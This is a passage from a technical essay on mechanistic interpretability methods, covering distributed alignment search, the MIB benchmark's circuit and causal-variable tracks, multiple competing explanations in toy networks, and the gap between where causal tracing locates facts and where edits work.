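An edit that does nothing would score about 50%, because it would fail almost every Cause test and pass every Iso test. Several methods in the table therefore do no better than leaving the model alone, which is a good reason to report Cause and Iso separately. Ordinary DAS learns directions only from cases where the answer should change, while the multi-task version, which Huang and colleagues introduced, also trains on cases where it should stay the same.

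All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The cause may be the model itself, but it could also be that all five methods looked for a linear subspace at the entity's last token. Isolation can also be low when the edit works correctly. If the model infers a city's language from its country, changing the country *should* change the language, but the benchmark would count this as an error.

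The result also depends on the layer. For a city's country, multi-task DAS had an Iso score of about 0.5 at layer 8 and 0.8 at layer 16. An experimenter who tested only layer 8 might conclude that the model doesn't represent the country separately.

### Telling two accounts apart

One of the two tracks in *MIB* tests whether part of an activation plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. Its multiple-choice task shows how to design prompts on which two accounts disagree. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, so the model answers "D". The source prompt labels its options P to S, and the second is right. The experimenter then swaps in coordinates from the source run:

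- If they hold the position of the right option, the answer should become "B".
- If they hold the answer letter itself, it should become "Q".

With the same labels in both prompts, both accounts would predict "B" and the experiment couldn't separate them.

An arithmetic task uses the same approach. In 17 + 25 the units add up to 12, so there is a 1 to carry, while 30 + 47 has nothing to carry. Swapping only the carry from the second sum into the first should change 42 to 32. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

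| Method | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected raw dimensions | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected SAE features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

There is good evidence that the model uses the position of the right option as a variable, at least in some layers, but not that it uses the carry. Llama may add numbers in some other way, or it may store the carry in a form that linear methods can't isolate. DAS has an advantage throughout because it trains its directions on this kind of swap, and Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that such training can inflate effects. SAE features did no better than raw dimensions.

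### Testing methods against a known answer

The other track in *MIB* scores methods for finding circuits. Let m be the logit difference, N the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with every component replaced by its value from another prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the connections, the two scores are

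CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A high CPR means the method finds components that help the model perform the task. A CMD near 0 means the circuits it finds behave like the full model, which is closer to what an explanation needs. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

Neither score shows whether a method has found the right circuit, because nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary language model. *MIB* therefore also includes InterpBench, a model trained to solve the Mary-and-John task with a circuit that its designers chose. For this model, AUROC measures how well a method separates connections inside the circuit from those outside it. The best method, which approximates the effect of patching with gradients, scored 0.81. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, which is worse than chance, although it had one of the best CMD scores in GPT-2 Small (0.02). *MIB*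 suggests two general reasons why exact patching can do badly: its long running time limited the number of examples, and testing connections one at a time can miss how they act together. These results suggest that a method can do well on faithfulness in one model and fail to recover a known circuit in another.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares new methods from several teams in a shared task based on this benchmark. One method resampled the training prompts and kept only connections whose effect had a consistent sign. It reached a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task in four models. It did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where it scored 0.45 and a simple gradient method scored 0.09. Another team averaged the results of several methods and raised the CPR in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact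 patching. A CPR that high means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, so they can't fully explain its behaviour.

These results include no InterpBench scores for the new methods, so they show progress in imitating the model but not yet in recovering a known circuit. Arad and colleagues also report that a team using low-dimensional and non-linear maps made large gains in finding causal variables. Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm, so those gains would be more convincing with evidence that the same maps fail on an untrained model.

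### When several explanations pass the same tests

An explanation that passes a test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

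They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these sub-networks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each sub-network had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". They tested two of 56 candidate algorithms by looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms had matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

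As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

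These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits can differ by a single connection and still count separately. The full network may also use two separate circuits that each compute XOR, as in the earlier example where either of two components was enough. Two different algorithms that match the same network perfectly are harder to reconcile, and further swaps of the same kind can't decide between them.

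Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the model, which is how they read Wu and colleagues' reply to the subspace illusion. This is reasonable for someone who wants a steering method, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the model normally computes the answer as described. A second response is to demand more of an explanation, for example by requiring it to account for all of the network's internal states and to include a causal reason for leaving out any component. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less, because one extra connection is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. A third response is to require several independent kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists often do.

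The problem may also be worse in toy networks than in large language models, which perform many tasks at once and so could leave less room for alternative explanations. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Current methods fall far short of showing that an explanation is unique, so I think researchers should search for alternatives and report which ones the experiment excluded.

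Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method, is one way to apply a stricter standard. The experimenter replaces activations with those from any input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Suppose the explanation is that only the animal's identity matters at some site. Copying the activation from a different prompt about spiders should then leave the answer at "8". If the answer changes, the explanation is incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

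### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Rival explanations can also differ about location. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT models. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where tracing finds a fact is the best one to edit, and found that tracing results gave essentially no guidance about which layer to choose. They could change a fact by editing weights in layers where tracing did not place it.

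Tracing may still be correct, because it tests which activations restore the original answer, while editing tests where new content can override it. Edits at several layers can supply the input that a later component uses, and some may work through dormant directions, as in the subspace illusion.

Later researchers applied the point to activation edits. Wang and Veitch (2024) found a case in which optimised edits at random locations worked as well as edits at the supposedly relevant ones. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, argue that an effective edit may be necessary to support a claim about location but is not sufficient, because edits elsewhere may work equally well. They therefore train edits to switch the answer while changing as few places as possible and leaving unrelated tokens alone.

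Stoehr and colleagues' method multiplies each activation by a learned number, so it can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already produces but can't add a new direction. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, this takes 912 numbers, compared with about 1.46 million for a separate steering vector at every layer and position. On two simple tasks, the method was roughly as effective as the steering vectors and changed far fewer places. When Stoehr and colleagues trained the steering vectors several times, the directions differed every time, while the places with the largest changes in activation length were more consistent. So repeating the training is a simple way to check whether a learned direction is one of many that would work.

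### What each claim requires

The table lists the minimum evidence needed for each claim, from weakest to strongest. Each claim also requires the evidence in the rows above it. Even the evidence in the last row supports its claim only over the rival explanations the experimenter has tested.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| This edit changes the output (a bare effect) | Edited and unedited runs differ on held-out prompts, and the code passes the checks with a known result |
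| The edited content causes the change (a controlled effect) | The edit does better than matched controls and produces the particular answer that its content predicts |
| The site carries this content between the tested prompts | Copying the whole activation from a source run has a clear effect there, and the claim doesn't rest on a learned edit having a larger one |
| The coordinate does the same work on other prompts | With directions, layer and strength fixed, the edit works on new entities and templates, and on prompts that request something else; sources with the same computation or the same answer don't explain the effect |
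| The coordinate represents this attribute and not a related one | The target changes while other attributes stay within a tolerance set beforehand, and the edit does better on both counts together than no edit at all |
| The unedited model relies on the coordinate (natural use) | Changing or removing its natural value alters the behaviour as predicted, the edited activations stay close to natural ones in this and later layers, and the experimenter has tested for compensation |
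| The model normally computes the answer this way | Edits to each proposed step have the predicted effect, including on prompts where rival accounts predict something else, and changing what the explanation leaves out has little effect |
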